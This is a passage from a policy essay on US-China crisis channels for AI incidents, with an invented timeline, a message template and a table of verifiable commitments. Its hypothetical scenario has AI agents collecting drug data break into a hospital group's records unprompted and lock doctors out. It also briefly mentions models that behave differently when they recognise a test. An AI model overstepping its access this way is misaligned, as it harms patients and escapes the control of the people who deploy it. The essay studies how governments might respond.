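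The most practical compromise is a standard message form used over separate lines between pairs of countries. The United States could send China a full account of an incident and send every other government only the internet addresses to block, perhaps through the UN's directory of cyber contacts. Countries could join one at a time, and a dispute between two of them would close only the line they share.

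### One incident, hour by hour

The following incident and its timings are invented. On a Tuesday in January, a Chinese company's AI agents are collecting data on drug side effects. They get into the records system of a nine-hospital group in Ohio, and their attempts to copy the database lock the doctors out. Nobody told the agents to do this, and no Chinese official knows about it. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Ohio.

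| Hours after the outage | Ohio / Beijing | With only a leaders' line | With staffed centres, agreed triggers and a message template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 a.m. / 3 p.m. | The hospitals switch to paper and divert ambulances | The same |
| 3 | 5 a.m. / 6 p.m. | Investigators trace the traffic to servers in China, but nobody wants to wake the president with a guess | Investigators find the same trail, and a duty officer sends Beijing a question at 5.30 |
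| 4 | 6 a.m. / 7 p.m. | White House staff collect the agencies' views | Beijing acknowledges the question and starts calling whoever rents the servers |
| 7 | 9 a.m. / 10 p.m. | The president hears that China has probably attacked American hospitals, and advisers prepare a cyber operation against the servers | The company has stopped its agents, and Beijing sends a list of the accounts they used |
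| 10 | Noon / 1 a.m. | The president's message reaches Beijing, where Xi's aides have never heard of the incident | The hospitals have closed those accounts and are restoring their records |
| 14 | 4 p.m. / 5 a.m. | No answer has come, and the president must decide whether to approve the operation | The president holds back while experts compare Beijing's list with the hospitals' own records |
| 20 | 10 p.m. / 11 a.m. | Beijing replies that it was an accident, possibly after American hackers have shut down the servers | Engineers on both sides are still comparing records |

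The first decision to change is when to ask, because a duty officer can ask on a hunch, while a president's staff will want to be fairly sure before he contacts Xi. Beijing therefore gets the question six and a half hours sooner, early in the evening instead of at one in the morning. The hospitals then know which accounts to close while patients are still waiting. When the president considers retaliation, he has an explanation and something his experts can check.

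Other decisions stay much the same. The president may still not believe Beijing, and the hospitals will still want compensation. If Chinese intelligence had ordered the intrusion, Beijing would have promptly acknowledged the American centre's message and then denied responsibility.

The example also favours the centres by assuming that a Chinese duty officer is allowed to phone a company without asking a superior, that somebody there answers, and that Chinese secrecy rules allow the list to leave the country. If any of those assumptions fails, the results in the right-hand column become more like those in the column beside it. A leaders' line could also do better than it does here if both presidents let their staff send open questions over it. Much of the gain comes from the trigger and the form, which cost less than the equipment.

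The first American message, sent at 5.30 a.m., might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, type and time | 1; question; 5.30 a.m. in Washington, 6.30 p.m. in Beijing |
| Is the harm continuing? | Yes, at nine hospitals |
| What we have seen | Automated logins since 1.40 a.m.; patient records unavailable since 2 a.m. |
| System involved | Probably AI agents; developer unknown; internet addresses attached |
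| Cause | Unknown |
| What else we do not know | Whether anybody intended this, and whether the servers at these addresses are under somebody else's control |
| What we have done | Disconnected intensive care systems; saved copies of the logs |
| What we ask you to do | Find who controls these addresses, stop any agents, and keep their records |
| Reply requested | Acknowledgement by 6 a.m.; first answer by 9.30 a.m. |
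| Who may see this | Officials and the companies concerned; the addresses may go to anyone who needs to block them |
| Next message | 7.30 a.m., or sooner if something changes |

European rules suggested some of the fields. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports on high-risk AI systems as an early warning system for the authorities. RSM, a consultancy, tells companies to be ready to give the system's identifiers, the number of users affected, the root cause and the proposed remedies. In the first hours, a field for what the sender doesn't know is more useful than one for the root cause, which invites a guess that the sender may have to withdraw.

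RSM also tells companies to preserve their logs and avoid altering a system before they notify the authorities. That protects the evidence, but a hospital can't leave an intruder in its intensive care systems for the sake of an inquiry. A workable compromise is to save copies of the evidence before altering the system.

### Where inspection begins

Nothing in the right-hand column limits what AI either country can build. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, accepts that crisis channels would not constrain American AI development. It objects to what the channels might lead to, warning that the 1922 naval arms treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks.

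Some proposals are borderline. The test is whether the other side could notice a broken promise without looking inside a developer's computers.

| Feature | Does it limit development? | How could the other side detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, template, tests and acknowledgements | No | A message fails to arrive |
| A duty to report listed incidents | No | Sometimes the victim finds out anyway |
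| Exchange of testing methods | No | It can try the methods on its own models |
| Advance notice of large training runs | No, but it reveals plans | By monitoring data centres |
| A promise to keep a dangerous agent switched off | Only for that agent | By inspecting the developer's systems |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Yes | By seeing the tests, or repeating them |
| A pause in development | Yes | By inspecting data centres |

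In 2024, Ruhl proposed that governments notify each other of major training runs, by analogy with the notice of missile launches in the 1971 agreement. At the time, a US executive order required companies to report such runs to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. One weakness of the analogy is that radar and satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, whereas a data centre doing a training run looks from outside like any other busy data centre. Notice of training runs may seem a small request, but it would soon lead to arguments about monitoring.

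Exchanging test methods is a safer option. Sheehan told the Brookings discussion that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding restraints. His examples included testing for loss of control and testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested in May 2026 that the two governments begin with how to test models for extreme risks. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own evaluations and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This suggests the two sides can compare findings without handing over their models.

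Carnegie also compares such testing to the crash tests cars undergo before sale, which moves its proposal from exchanging methods towards setting a condition for release. Abiri wants the next talks to take up the same subject, which may well matter more than the channel. But a government that promised to hold back unsafe models would want to see the other side's test results and know whether they were genuine.

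ChinaTalk hopes that a working group will start with easy exchanges of information and "ratchet up" into real cooperation, which is roughly the expansion that R Street fears. Washington and Beijing could satisfy both by covering tests and training runs in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over inspecting a data centre wouldn't stop duty officers from staffing the crisis channel.
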